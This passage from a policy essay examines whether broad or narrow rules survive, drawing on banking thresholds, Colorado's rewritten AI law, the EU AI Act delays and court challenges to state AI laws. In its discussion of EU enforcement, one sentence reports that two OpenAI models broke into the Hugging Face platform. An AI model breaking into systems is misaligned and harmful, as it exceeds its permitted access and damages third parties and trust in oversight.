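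Her remedy is a sunset clause, under which a law expires unless Congress renews it. She suggests a review after five or six years. A panel of independent experts would judge the law against criteria written into it and recommend repeal, renewal or revision. If the responsible committees did nothing, the full House and Senate would vote on the recommendation.

Coffee objects that banks would dominate the review once the public had lost interest. He also thinks sunsets are unnecessary because Congress and regulators usually fix excessive rules fairly quickly, citing the Sarbanes-Oxley audit duty. Romano replies that this correction took eight years and an act of Congress. She adds that unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers are well organised too, and that businesses often disagree with one another. She thinks banks would find a public review harder to control than the technical work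 of writing rules.

Romano is right that eight years is a long time for small companies to pay for a duty that most people think is excessive. She also has some evidence that sunsets need not destroy useful institutions. In the late 1970s, 35 states adopted sunset reviews for their agencies, and the reviews led to improvements without ending any major agency. Congress created the Commodity Futures Trading Commission in 1974 with an expiry date and has repeatedly renewed it.

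But under a sunset clause, a law's supporters have to win a vote to keep it. With a five-year clause, Dodd-Frank would have needed renewal in 2015, when Republicans controlled both the House and the Senate. President Obama could veto a repeal, but he could not make Congress pass a renewal. His main threat after the swaps vote, reported in American Banker's *White House*, was to veto further spending bills that changed the act. That threat could not have stopped the act from expiring. Congress might still have renewed the popular parts, but the banks would have been in a much stronger position to demand changes.

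Coffee and Romano disagree partly because Coffee counts the exemptions, delays and weak enforcement that reduce what a law does, while Romano counts the years that a flawed duty stays in force. Both problems can occur under one statute, since an industry can often weaken enforcement more easily than Congress can rewrite a bad provision.

### Whether exempting smaller firms protects a rule

A size threshold can help a rule survive by removing many of its opponents. Large firms also can no longer argue against the rule by pointing to small competitors struggling with the same paperwork. The Sarbanes-Oxley audit duty is the best evidence. Strict bank supervision is weaker evidence. The largest banks kept most of their duties after 2018, but Congress might have kept those duties anyway.

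Exempting small banks from the Volcker rule did not satisfy its opponents. Congress exempted these banks in 2018, and regulators loosened the rule for larger banks over the next two years. The exemption probably didn't cause the loosening, since regulators were already proposing their changes when Congress passed it; the same deregulatory politics produced both.

Thresholds can also move more than once. Congress exempted the smallest companies from the Sarbanes-Oxley audit duty, then added the exemption for newly listed ones just two years later. Once legislators accept that size justifies an exemption, they only have to argue about where to set the threshold. They can change a number with one sentence in a bill, and few voters have a view on whether $50 billion or $250 billion is right.

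The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 tested whether the 2018 threshold had left out important banks. The Congressional Research Service had noted that the bank's parent company had recently passed $50 billion in assets. Under the old rule, the company would have entered strict supervision after four quarters above that level. By the end of 2022, it had grown to about $209 billion, still below the new automatic threshold.

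Silicon Valley Bank had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were too large for insurance to cover in full. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March, and regulators closed the bank the next day. They then protected all its deposits, including amounts above the insurance limit, because they feared the panic would spread. The bank's failure undermines the assumption that only banks above $250 billion could threaten the wider system.

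People still dispute whether the 2018 law contributed to Silicon Valley Bank's failure. The Federal Reserve's review, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, concluded that the law and the looser approach that followed made supervision less effective. In 2019 the Federal Reserve used its new discretion to exempt most banks of this size from its main liquidity requirement. The review estimated that Silicon Valley Bank would have fallen about 9% short of the earlier requirement in December 2022, which could have forced it to act sooner.

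Defenders of the 2018 law answered that supervisors already had the power to deal with such basic problems. Barr's review gave them some support, because it also found that supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses and acted too slowly after finding them. The bank might also have passed the stress tests of the time, which mostly assumed that interest rates would fall. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators Dodd-Frank is named after, also doubted that the higher threshold was to blame. He had a stake in the question, since he had supported raising the threshold and sat on the board of Signature Bank, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank.

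The change probably made the failure somewhat more likely, but nobody has shown that the old rules would have prevented it. The Federal Reserve was also partly responsible. Congress had narrowed the automatic coverage, but the Federal Reserve could have kept stricter requirements for banks of this size. It was loosening its own rules at the time.

Coffee had warned about banks in this range five years earlier, pointing out that Countrywide, the mortgage lender at the centre of the 2008 crisis, would have fallen between $50 billion and $250 billion. The Congressional Budget Office also expected the higher threshold to make a large bank failure slightly more likely, and put the total cost to the budget at $114 million over ten years. The government's first estimate of the loss from Silicon Valley Bank was about $20 billion. The forecast could still have been right, since a 0.5% chance of losing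 $20 billion averages $100 million. But legislators could easily accept an average that small without thinking much about the rare large loss.

In the two years after the failure, Congress did not restore the old threshold. This fits poorly with Coffee's theory, which predicts stricter laws after a crisis, although the quick rescue of depositors may have prevented the anger that he thinks such laws need. It is some evidence that size thresholds last, since Congress kept the new threshold even after an expensive failure just below it. This is less reassuring for safety, and a frontier AI law that exempts developers with low revenue could have a similar gap if one of them built a dangerous model.

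## Repeal, delay and rewriting of AI rules

Governments have changed their AI rules faster than Congress and regulators loosened Dodd-Frank, which took about a decade. In the eighteen months from January 2025, President Trump revoked the main US executive order on AI, Colorado replaced its law on high-risk systems, and the European Union postponed the heaviest duties in its AI Act. Colorado and the EU acted before the affected duties had begun, so nobody knows how well they would have worked. We can still compare what each government kept with what it dropped or postponed.

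### Colorado's 2024 law

Colorado's law set duties for developers, who build or sell AI systems, and deployers, who use them to make decisions about people. Both had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which means the use of AI in ways that unlawfully disadvantage people because of race, sex or another protected trait. Developers also had to give deployers information about a system's training and risks, publish a summary of how they managed those risks, and tell the attorney general if they discovered a significant risk of discrimination.

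Deployers had to run a risk management programme and write yearly impact assessments, which review what a system does and whom it might harm. They also had to tell people when AI was helping to make an important decision about them, and offer an appeal. A large landlord who used software to rank applicants would have had to examine it for bias before any applicant complained. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that fines could reach $20,000 per violation.

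Colorado's bill passed the House by 41 votes to 22 and the Senate by 28 to 7, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Its sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the state Senate, had worked with a Connecticut senator on identical bills that other states could use as a framework. But Connecticut's governor announced that he would veto his state's version, and Colorado went ahead alone. TechNet, an industry group, warned that the state could become an island of regulation, while the attorney general's office testified that the bill might have too few safeguards.

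Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat who had founded internet companies, signed the bill in May 2024 "with reservations". His signing letter criticised its "complex compliance regime" and warned that a patchwork of state rules could discourage innovation. The duties would not start until February 2026. Polis urged industry leaders and others to use the time to "fine tune the provisions", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024).

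### Two years of negotiation

Legislators failed to amend the law in their regular 2025 session, and a late attempt to postpone it also failed. Polis then put the law on the agenda of an August special session, which he had called mainly to close a $750 million budget gap. By then he was also worried about what the law would cost state and local governments, according to Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025).

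On the Sunday of that session, legislators seemed close to a deal with consumer advocates and the technology industry, but it collapsed by Monday morning. The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* attributes the collapse to opposition from business and technology leaders. Representative Brianna Titone withdrew as a co-sponsor of the special-session bill and said the big technology companies "do not want any liability".

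The legislature settled for moving the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. The final votes were 48 to 14 in the House and 29 to 3 in the Senate. Democrats cast 15 of the 17 votes against, because they opposed the delay.

Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the old duties were due to start. The new duties apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly records seven votes against the replacement, whereas 29 legislators had opposed the 2024 law. Rodriguez sponsored both laws.

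| Subject | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care to prevent it | No separate duty, but existing anti-discrimination laws apply |
| Internal checks | Risk programmes and yearly impact assessments | None, but companies must keep records for three years |
| Reports of discrimination | To the attorney general | None |
| Notice that a company is using the technology | Required | Required, with less detail |
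| After an unfavourable decision | Reasons, correction of data and an appeal | An explanation within 30 days, correction of data and human review |
| Blame for discrimination | No special rule | Courts divide it by fault, and contracts cannot shift it |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days' notice to fix the problem (until 2030) |

The 2024 law already provided for human review and data correction, though people often describe them as additions in the new law. The new law mostly changes the details. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* explains that the reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, and cannot simply accept the software's output. But a company has to offer review only where it is "commercially reasonable". The right to correct data covers facts but not scores or predictions.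 For example, a job applicant could correct a file that lists the wrong degree but could not demand a higher ranking.

### Overreach corrected, or protection lost

Supporters of the replacement think the first law went too far. The Sum & Substance's *Polis immediately signs regulatory-review, artificial-intelligence bills into law* reports that Polis and several others said at the signing that Colorado needed a new framework for AI, and it connects the change with a wider effort to make the state more competitive. The sponsors made a more moderate case in Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, presenting the bill as a balance between protecting consumers and keeping the burden on businesses reasonable.

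In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, says that legislators removed important safety and testing requirements. EPIC also objects that the new law exempts many likely users of the technology and does not let people sue under it.

EPIC's complaint about testing is serious. An applicant rejected because of a biased ranking system can learn from a notice that software was involved, but usually cannot tell that it also ranks other women or older applicants too low. That pattern is visible only when someone compares many applicants, as the impact assessments would have required.

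In *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, the law firm Goodwin says it thinks companies may test their AI systems for discrimination anyway. Under the 2026 law, neither a software company nor its customer can use a contract to make the other pay for its own share of a discrimination claim, so each has a reason to test the system and keep evidence that it took care. This is plausible for companies that expect to be sued, but people have to suspect discrimination before they sue, and fewer will suspect it without assessments.

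Lawyers also disagree about the new law's scope. Davis Wright Tremaine calls it "significantly narrower", while Goodwin thinks the law may apply to decisions in which software plays a smaller part. Goodwin's reading is doubtful, because the law requires the output to have an actual effect on the decision. But the law is still fairly broad by American standards. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the law covers insurance and public benefits, while California's comparable rules do not, and apply only when software substantially replaces human judgement.

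Both accounts of Colorado have some merit. The state kept individuals' right to an explanation and a review, but gave up trying to make companies find discrimination in advance. That was the core of the 2024 law, so the law did not last in the sense used here.

### What the European Union delayed

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties were to start in stages. The bans came first, in February 2025, along with a duty on companies to make sure their staff understood AI well enough ("AI literacy"). Rules for general-purpose models followed in August 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as toys and lifts, in August 2027.

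Companies were supposed to show that they met the high-risk duties by following technical standards, but both the bodies writing the standards and national governments fell behind. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, notes that only eight of the EU's 27 member states had told the European Commission about their contact points for AI enforcement by March 2026. The deadline had been August 2025.

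The Commission, which proposes EU laws, suggested amendments in November 2025. They were part of a wider effort to reduce paperwork and make European companies more competitive, according to *Artificial Intelligence* by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start only once the standards and other support were ready. It also wanted to end the literacy duty on companies and stop requiring them to register systems they had judged not to be high-risk.

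Parliament and the member governments accepted only some of this. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that they chose fixed dates instead of waiting for the standards, kept registration in a simpler form after data protection authorities objected, and softened but kept the literacy duty. Parliament approved the text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have started.

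| Part of the AI Act | Who must comply | Original start | After the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans | Sellers and users of AI | February 2025 | Kept, with a ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or of children, added from 2 December 2026 |
| AI literacy | Companies that supply or use AI | February 2025 | Companies must support staff learning but need not guarantee a particular level |
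| General-purpose models | Developers of those models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Kept on schedule |
| Transparency | Suppliers of chatbots and AI generators, and some users | August 2026 | Mostly on schedule, but existing generators had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Suppliers and users in areas such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | Delayed to 2 December 2027 |
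| High-risk AI in products | Mainly manufacturers | August 2027 | Delayed to 2 August 2028, with machinery moved to a separate law |

The delay also lets more high-risk systems avoid the new duties after the deadline passes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that if a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new deadline, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A company that would have missed the August 2026 date therefore has 16 more months to bring a stand-alone system to market under this exception. The exception is less valuable because AI designs change often, but a hiring tool that works well enough might stay the same for years.

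The amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so an AI feature that just makes a product more convenient is high-risk only if its failure could endanger someone. Most people would probably accept this cut in coverage.

The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) maintains that the law keeps its main provisions and its risk-based approach after the reform. Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the act overregulates, complains that the reform did not go far enough. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only bought itself time. She is right that most of the high-risk duties remain in the law. But they protect nobody until companies have to follow them, and each delay gives opponents another chance to weaken them.

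Another delay is possible. The fixed dates apply even if the standards are late again, which could recreate the problem legislators faced in 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was still collecting comments in late 2026 on a form that some users of high-risk systems will need by December 2027.

### High-risk systems and general-purpose models

The contrast between high-risk systems and general-purpose models is the best evidence in the AI Act that narrow coverage helps rules last. The high-risk duties apply to employers, banks, public bodies and manufacturers across Europe, while the duties on general-purpose models apply to a much smaller group of developers. The same legislators considered both in 2026 and delayed only the high-risk duties. The law firm Steptoe confirms that the amendments did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models.

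Enforcement has also begun. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, part of the Commission, has been able to demand documents from these developers, evaluate their models, order changes and impose fines. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk reports that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. The 2026 amendments also extended the AI Office's authority over products a company builds on its own models.

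The AI Office may not have the staff to use these powers well. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post, Gao reports. Three civil society groups point out in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about their own models. The EU could leave these duties in force for years without checking whether developers follow them.

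The two sets of duties also differ in more than coverage. The rules for general-purpose models had already applied for a year when legislators amended the act, and developers could follow a code of practice, while the standards for high-risk systems were still unfinished. One office in Brussels enforces the general-purpose rules, so enforcement did not depend on 27 governments appointing authorities. The EU says it delayed the high-risk duties because companies could not comply efficiently without standards and authorities. That explanation would make sense even if the duties had covered only ten companies.

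Other parts of the act help to separate these explanations. The transparency rules cover many businesses and had not started when the amendments passed, yet they began almost on time. They are fairly cheap to follow, since a company can often comply by telling customers that they are talking to a chatbot. Legislators weakened the literacy duty even though it was already in force, partly because of the burden on small companies. It was also open-ended, because a company could not easily know when its employees understood AI well enough. Neither wide coverage nor timing by itself decided whether a duty survived intact. Legislators left duties alone more often when companies could tell what to do and do it cheaply.

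Legislators added the new ban on sexual images in the same regulation that delayed other duties, so the EU is not simply retreating. The ban covers apps designed to undress people in photographs, and general image generators whose suppliers do not take reasonable precautions. The harm is specific and easy to recognise, which fits the idea that rules about one well-understood harm attract support, and here legislators added such a rule to one of the broadest AI laws in the world.

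### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was broad, giving federal agencies instructions on security, civil rights, jobs, privacy and much else. It also contained one duty with narrow coverage, which required companies training the largest models to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety test results. The threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations, the same as in California's SB 53. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents certain powers over industry.

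President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, on his first day in office, ending the narrow reporting duty along with the broad agenda. SB 53 places related duties on developers of similar models, and those duties are still in force because a president cannot revoke a state statute by order. This is probably the clearest example of a rule's legal form mattering more than its breadth.

But the new administration never made a separate decision about the reporting duty. The duty may have been repealed partly because it was in the same order as policies the administration disliked, on civil rights and other subjects. Presidents can keep part of what a predecessor did, as Biden did with the federal AI inventories. If Biden had put the reporting duty in its own order, Trump might have overlooked it or even chosen to keep it.

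Legal form also does not explain why Trump wanted to revoke Biden's order. Presidents can easily cancel earlier orders, but Lowande and Poznansky found that they leave most in place. Biden's order was prominent and recent, and the change of party gave Trump a motive to revoke it.

### The case for statutes and several enforcers

The 2026 Asterisk essay on AI policy argues from the order's revocation that AI laws should still work when the president or an agency is hostile to them. This applies the engineering idea of graceful degradation, in which a well-designed system keeps working after a part fails, as an aircraft can land after losing an engine. The essay says that making AI laws this resilient requires putting duties in statutes and giving more than one body the means to enforce them.

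The essay proposes giving Congress its own technical experts again, in addition to the whistleblower bill that lets people go to court if the Department of Labor stalls. It also makes a more ambitious proposal for a federally funded network of experts, based at the Federal Trade Commission, to help state attorneys general, state regulators and courts evaluate AI products. The essay concedes that spreading authority this way could also slow a future administration with good policies.

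Colorado's experience supports the argument for several enforcers. Only the attorney general could enforce the 2024 law, so when his office agreed to hold off during xAI's lawsuit against it, nobody else could enforce it. If job applicants had been able to sue, they might have done so. But a right to sue would also have given businesses more reason to fight the law, which could have made it harder to pass or keep. The August 2025 deal had already failed in a dispute over liability.

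A statute also protects a rule only as long as legislators want to keep it, as Colorado's replacement law showed. Congress itself defunded the technical office that the essay proposes restoring.

### Which explanation fits best

A change in the party in power explains the repeal of the executive order well, but it does little to explain why Colorado rewrote its law. Democrats controlled Colorado's legislature and governorship throughout, and the same majority leader sponsored both the original law and the rewrite. Federal pressure on states may have added to the case for a rewrite, but Governor Polis had asked for changes while Biden was still president.

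Several Democratic legislators blamed lobbying by technology companies. Their explanation is credible, given how the August deal ended, but lobbying alone does not explain much. The industry also fought California's frontier AI bills, and one of them, SB 53, became law and is still in force. The legislators gave no figures for what companies spent, so we cannot tell whether Colorado's law faced unusually expensive opposition.

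The long gap between passage and effect probably mattered more. Colorado's law was due to start almost 21 months after Polis signed it, which gave opponents the regular 2025 session and the August special session to change it. The August delay then gave them the 2026 session as well. Throughout that time, the law had no beneficiaries to defend it. SB 53, by contrast, took effect about three months after Governor Newsom signed it. The gap for the EU's stand-alone high-risk duties was two years and will now be three years and four months.

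However, a law's breadth may cause the long gap between signing and taking effect. Legislators give companies more time when duties are heavy or cover many kinds of business, and a sceptical governor may sign a demanding bill only because it starts late. Polis praised the long timeline in the letter that set out his objections. Starting Colorado's law in three months might have protected it, but Polis might also have vetoed it.

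The burden on ordinary businesses is the explanation that best fits both Colorado and the EU. Colorado's heavy duties fell on employers, lenders and landlords as well as AI companies, and Polis also worried about public bodies. In Europe, Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the delay. They still had to tell customers about chatbots from August, but that was a much lighter duty. Banks have little reason to oppose a demanding rule that covers only a few AI developers, and only slightly more reason to oppose a light rule that covers every bank. Wide coverage seems to endanger a rule mainly when its duties are also heavy.

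Narrow AI rules have not always outlasted broad ones. The federal reporting duty covered few companies and ended after about 15 months. The EU's bans cover sellers and users of AI throughout the economy, and legislators have extended them. The AI Act as a whole is also still in force and will take full effect in 2028 if its new dates hold, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025). Most of these rules are less than three years old, and a list of the best-known cases probably leaves out minor AI laws that legislatures have quietly changed or ignored.

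A better comparison will begin on 1 January 2027, when Colorado's new law and California's rules on automated decisions are both due to start. Both cover many of the same decisions, including those about jobs, housing and loans. Colorado's law is a statute that applies when software has a real influence on the outcome. California's rules were issued by an agency and apply only when software largely replaces a person's judgement, though they also let people opt out. The two states differ in other ways, so the comparison will be imperfect, but for the first time people in both will be using such rights while businesses pay to provide them.

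## Challenges in court

Colorado may be unable to enforce its new law for months after it takes effect on 1 January 2027, because a lawsuit against the old law has paused enforcement of both. No judge has ruled on whether either law is constitutional. Supporters of narrow rules often argue that such rules are safer in court, and American judges do consider breadth. But judges use several separate tests, and a law can be narrow enough for one and too broad for another.

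### Where breadth enters the legal tests

| Test | What a court asks | Measure of breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Major questions doctrine | Did Congress clearly give a federal agency this much power? | Open wording, when an agency uses it to widen coverage or duties |
| Free speech scrutiny | If the law restricts or compels speech, does it fit its purpose closely enough? | Harms covered, compared with the speech affected |
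| Overbreadth | Does the law restrict a lot of protected speech, relative to its legitimate uses? | Coverage and open wording |
| Vagueness | Can people tell what the law requires? | Open wording |
| Interstate commerce | Does a state law discriminate against other states' businesses or burden them too heavily? | Coverage outside the state |
| Severability | Can the rest of the law work without the invalid part? | Bundling |

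The burden of a law's duties hardly appears in the table. It matters when judges weigh burdens on interstate commerce, and sometimes in speech cases, but an expensive duty is not unconstitutional for that reason alone. In the legislature, however, heavy duties did the most damage to Colorado's 2024 law. Lightening a bill's duties to calm its opponents may therefore do little to protect it in court.

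Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court expects a federal agency that claims a power of great economic or political importance to show that Congress clearly granted it. General words in an old statute are usually not enough. The doctrine does not limit new statutes passed by Congress or state legislatures. A federal AI rule based on an old law, as President Biden's reporting requirement for large models was, would be open to challenge under the doctrine.

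Free speech law has several levels of scrutiny. If a law singles out speech for its subject or message, judges normally apply strict scrutiny. The government must then show that it has a compelling reason for the law and that the law is narrowly tailored, meaning it restricts little more speech than it needs to. Laws on advertising and other commercial speech usually get intermediate scrutiny, which allows a looser fit between the law and its purpose. A duty to disclose plain facts about a product can get an even easier test. Narrowing a rule to one kind of speech can therefore trigger strict scrutiny, because the rule is then more likely to single out speech by its subject.

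Overbreadth is a ground for a facial challenge, which attacks a law as a whole. The challenger must show that the law restricts a substantial amount of protected speech relative to its legitimate uses. Suppose one law covers 1,000 online posts, 600 of them protected, and another covers 100,000 posts, 2,000 of them protected. The second law restricts more protected speech, but the first is much easier to strike down. Judges make this kind of comparison without counting posts. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court sent back facial challenges to Florida's and Texas's social media laws because the lower courts had not considered the full range of services the laws might cover. The laws' wide coverage made them harder to void in a single suit.

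A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if officials can enforce it however they like. Judges are stricter when a law carries criminal penalties or affects speech. An open-ended phrase like "reasonable care" can still survive a vagueness challenge, since American courts have applied it in accident cases for well over a century.

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and judges infer from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden them far more than the local benefits justify. But a state law can have large effects outside the state and still be valid. In National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers had lived in very small enclosures, although nearly all of that pork came from other states.

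If a court strikes down one part of a law, how much its supporters lose depends on severability, meaning whether the other parts can stand without it. A law that bundles many rules gives opponents more to attack, but it may also have more left if one part fails. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reviewed an order blocking all of a California law on children's online services. It kept the block on a requirement that businesses report on the risk that children would see harmful content, lifted the block on most of the rest, and sent the case back to the lower court to examine which parts could stand alone.

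### Tobacco: a broad claim, then a broad statute

Tobacco regulation shows the difference between a broad statute and a broad claim of authority under an old one, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has relied on each at different times. In 1996 the agency announced that nicotine was a drug and that cigarettes were devices for delivering it, which would have brought them under a 1938 statute on food, drugs and medical devices. Its fairly modest rules banned sales to people under 18 and limited advertising that might attract them.

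The Supreme Court rejected the FDA's claim of authority over tobacco by five votes to four in FDA v. Brown & Williamson (2000). The 1938 statute required the agency to keep unsafe drugs and devices off the market, so the majority reasoned that the FDA would have to ban cigarettes if it had authority over them. Yet Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965, including laws on warning labels, on the assumption that cigarettes would stay on sale. The FDA had used its power sparingly, but this did not help its case because the majority was judging the power the agency claimed.

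In 2009 Congress gave the FDA this authority through the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. The act covers how companies make, market and sell tobacco products, far more than the 1996 rules did, and it required the FDA to reissue most of those rules. It also addressed the Court's main concern by forbidding the agency to ban cigarettes altogether. Tobacco companies challenged the act, and in 2012 a federal appeals court upheld most of it but struck down a ban on colour and pictures in most tobacco advertising because it restricted too much harmless speech.

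The longest fight has been over one of the act's most specific duties, to print colour pictures of smoking's harms on cigarette packs. The same appeals court accepted in 2012 that Congress could require such pictures. Five months later another appeals court threw out the FDA's first set, finding too little evidence that they would reduce smoking. The FDA issued a second set in 2020. A Texas judge rejected it on free speech grounds in 2022, and an appeals court reversed him in 2024. In January 2025, more than fifteen years after Congress ordered the pictures, he suspended the set again, this time because the statute listed nine warnings and the FDA had written eleven.

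The picture rule was narrow in who it covered, what harm it addressed and what companies had to do. It still did worse than the broad act containing it because it made companies publish a message against their own product. That suggests the kind of duty a rule imposes can matter more in court than its breadth.

### Climate rules under the Clean Air Act

The Clean Air Act of 1970 defines "air pollutant" very broadly. In Massachusetts v. EPA (2007), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the definition included greenhouse gases, though few legislators had been thinking about climate change in 1970. In 2009, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its endangerment finding, which concluded that these gases threaten public health and welfare. Under the act, that finding required the agency to limit emissions from new vehicles.

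The Court later became less generous to the EPA. In 2014 it stopped the agency from requiring permits for huge numbers of smaller buildings and plants solely because they emitted greenhouse gases. The EPA could still set limits for large plants that needed permits for other pollutants. The ruling drastically cut the number of businesses covered, but the agency could still cover sources responsible for about 83% of greenhouse gas emissions from fixed sites, compared with the roughly 86% it had wanted.

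West Virginia v. EPA (2022) concerned a rarely used section of the Clean Air Act that lets the EPA set emission limits for existing power stations based on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had usually taken this to mean equipment or methods that a plant could adopt. In its 2015 Clean Power Plan, it also included a system-wide shift from coal to gas, wind and solar. The Court held by six votes to three that Congress had not clearly given the EPA the power to base limits on such a shift. The ruling left the act itself unchanged, and the agency could still require individual plants to run more cleanly. The plan had never taken effect because the Court suspended it in 2016, but the power industry still met the plan's 2030 emissions target by 2019.

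In February 2026, the Court similarly ruled that a 1977 emergency powers statute did not let President Trump impose tariffs. But only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, so the ruling is stronger evidence about that statute than about the doctrine.

That same month the EPA rescinded its endangerment finding and the vehicle limits that depended on it. The agency now says the act's section on vehicles does not authorise rules against global climate change, and cites the major questions doctrine in support. Health and environmental groups sued within days, and a coalition of states followed. Their best argument is that the Supreme Court already decided in 2007 that greenhouse gases fall under the act. The EPA's best reply is that the Court has since become much more suspicious of agencies finding large powers in old, general wording.

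The rescission shows that an agency can reverse its own reading of an openly worded statute, even without hostile judges. Congress did not change the section on vehicles between 2009 and 2026, yet the EPA went from reading it as a duty to regulate greenhouse gases to denying that it had the power to do so. A statute that named greenhouse gases and set a limit would have been harder to pass, but also much harder for an agency to reinterpret.

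Most of these cases support the idea that courts are harder on agencies' broad claims of authority under old statutes than on broad statutes themselves. Massachusetts v. EPA is the main exception. The pattern arises partly because a court can reject an agency's reading and leave the statute in place, but can void a statute only if it conflicts with the Constitution. The cases are a good reason to base a future federal AI rule on a new act of Congress. They are much less informative about state AI laws, which opponents have to challenge under the Constitution or a conflicting federal law.

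### The lawsuits against state AI laws

| Law | Main claims against it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 law and its replacement | Speech, commerce, vagueness, equal protection | Enforcement paused by agreement, with no ruling |
| California's training data law, AB 2013 | Speech, vagueness, taking of trade secrets | In force; an appeals court heard the case on 18 November |
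| California's election deepfake laws, AB 2839 and AB 2655 | Speech, conflict with a federal law on platforms | A judge ruled against both in August 2025 |
| Hawaii's election deepfake law | Speech | Blocked by a federal court |
| Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" | Speech, overbreadth | A judge refused to block it in September; xAI has appealed |

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought three of these cases within about eight months. Its suits cover a broad law on important decisions, a light disclosure duty and a ban aimed at one harm, so narrowness has not kept this particular opponent away.

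### xAI and the Justice Department against Colorado

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which the company filed on 9 April, turns the breadth of Colorado's 2024 law into several constitutional claims. One concerns geography. The law protected any Colorado resident, so xAI argues that it could reach a system that a company built, sold and used entirely in other states. This claim looks weak after the pork case, especially since xAI acknowledges that it has customers in Colorado.

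xAI argues that terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "historical discrimination" are too vague. It also objects that the attorney general, who alone could enforce the law, would write the rules that determine what it means. But clear rules can also resolve vagueness, and the case is now on hold until Colorado finishes them.

In its speech claim, xAI argues that Colorado would force its chatbot, Grok, to adopt the state's views on race and other subjects. xAI counts Grok, a general-purpose system, as high-risk because recruiters can use it to screen CVs and mortgage brokers can use it to process applications. The claim is stronger for a general-purpose chatbot than for software that only ranks job applicants, because for that software the law mostly regulated hiring. A judge could therefore agree with xAI and still leave the law in force for most companies, which would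 be an as-applied victory. xAI did ask the court to stop enforcement against itself.

The equal protection claim has little to do with breadth. Colorado's definition of algorithmic discrimination left out uses of AI meant to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination, and xAI argues that this favours one kind of discrimination over another. On 24 April the Justice Department joined the case, the first time it had intervened in a challenge to a state's AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The judge allowed this the same day. A 1964 statute entitles the federal government to join an equal protection case that its attorney general certifies as important, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*.

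*DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) summarises the department's two arguments. First, the law made companies liable for unequal results as well as intentional discrimination, which the department believes would push them to adjust their systems by race or sex. Second, the law's exception for diversity allowed intentional discrimination. The first argument matters well beyond Colorado, because federal employment law has also restricted practices with unequal results for decades. Colorado could answer that its definition covered only *unlawful* differences, and that a company can check for bias without using race to make decisions. But the department argues in its complaint, quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, that companies would have to act on the risk that a difference was unlawful before any court had ruled that it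 was.

The second argument is probably stronger, but it would threaten less of the law. In 2020 the Supreme Court considered a ban on automated calls that had an exception for collecting government debts. It struck down the exception as unconstitutional and kept the ban. A judge could have removed Colorado's diversity exception in the same way. Still, the exception gave opponents one of their clearest arguments, even though it made the law slightly narrower. An exception that reduces opposition in a legislature can therefore expose a law to a constitutional challenge.

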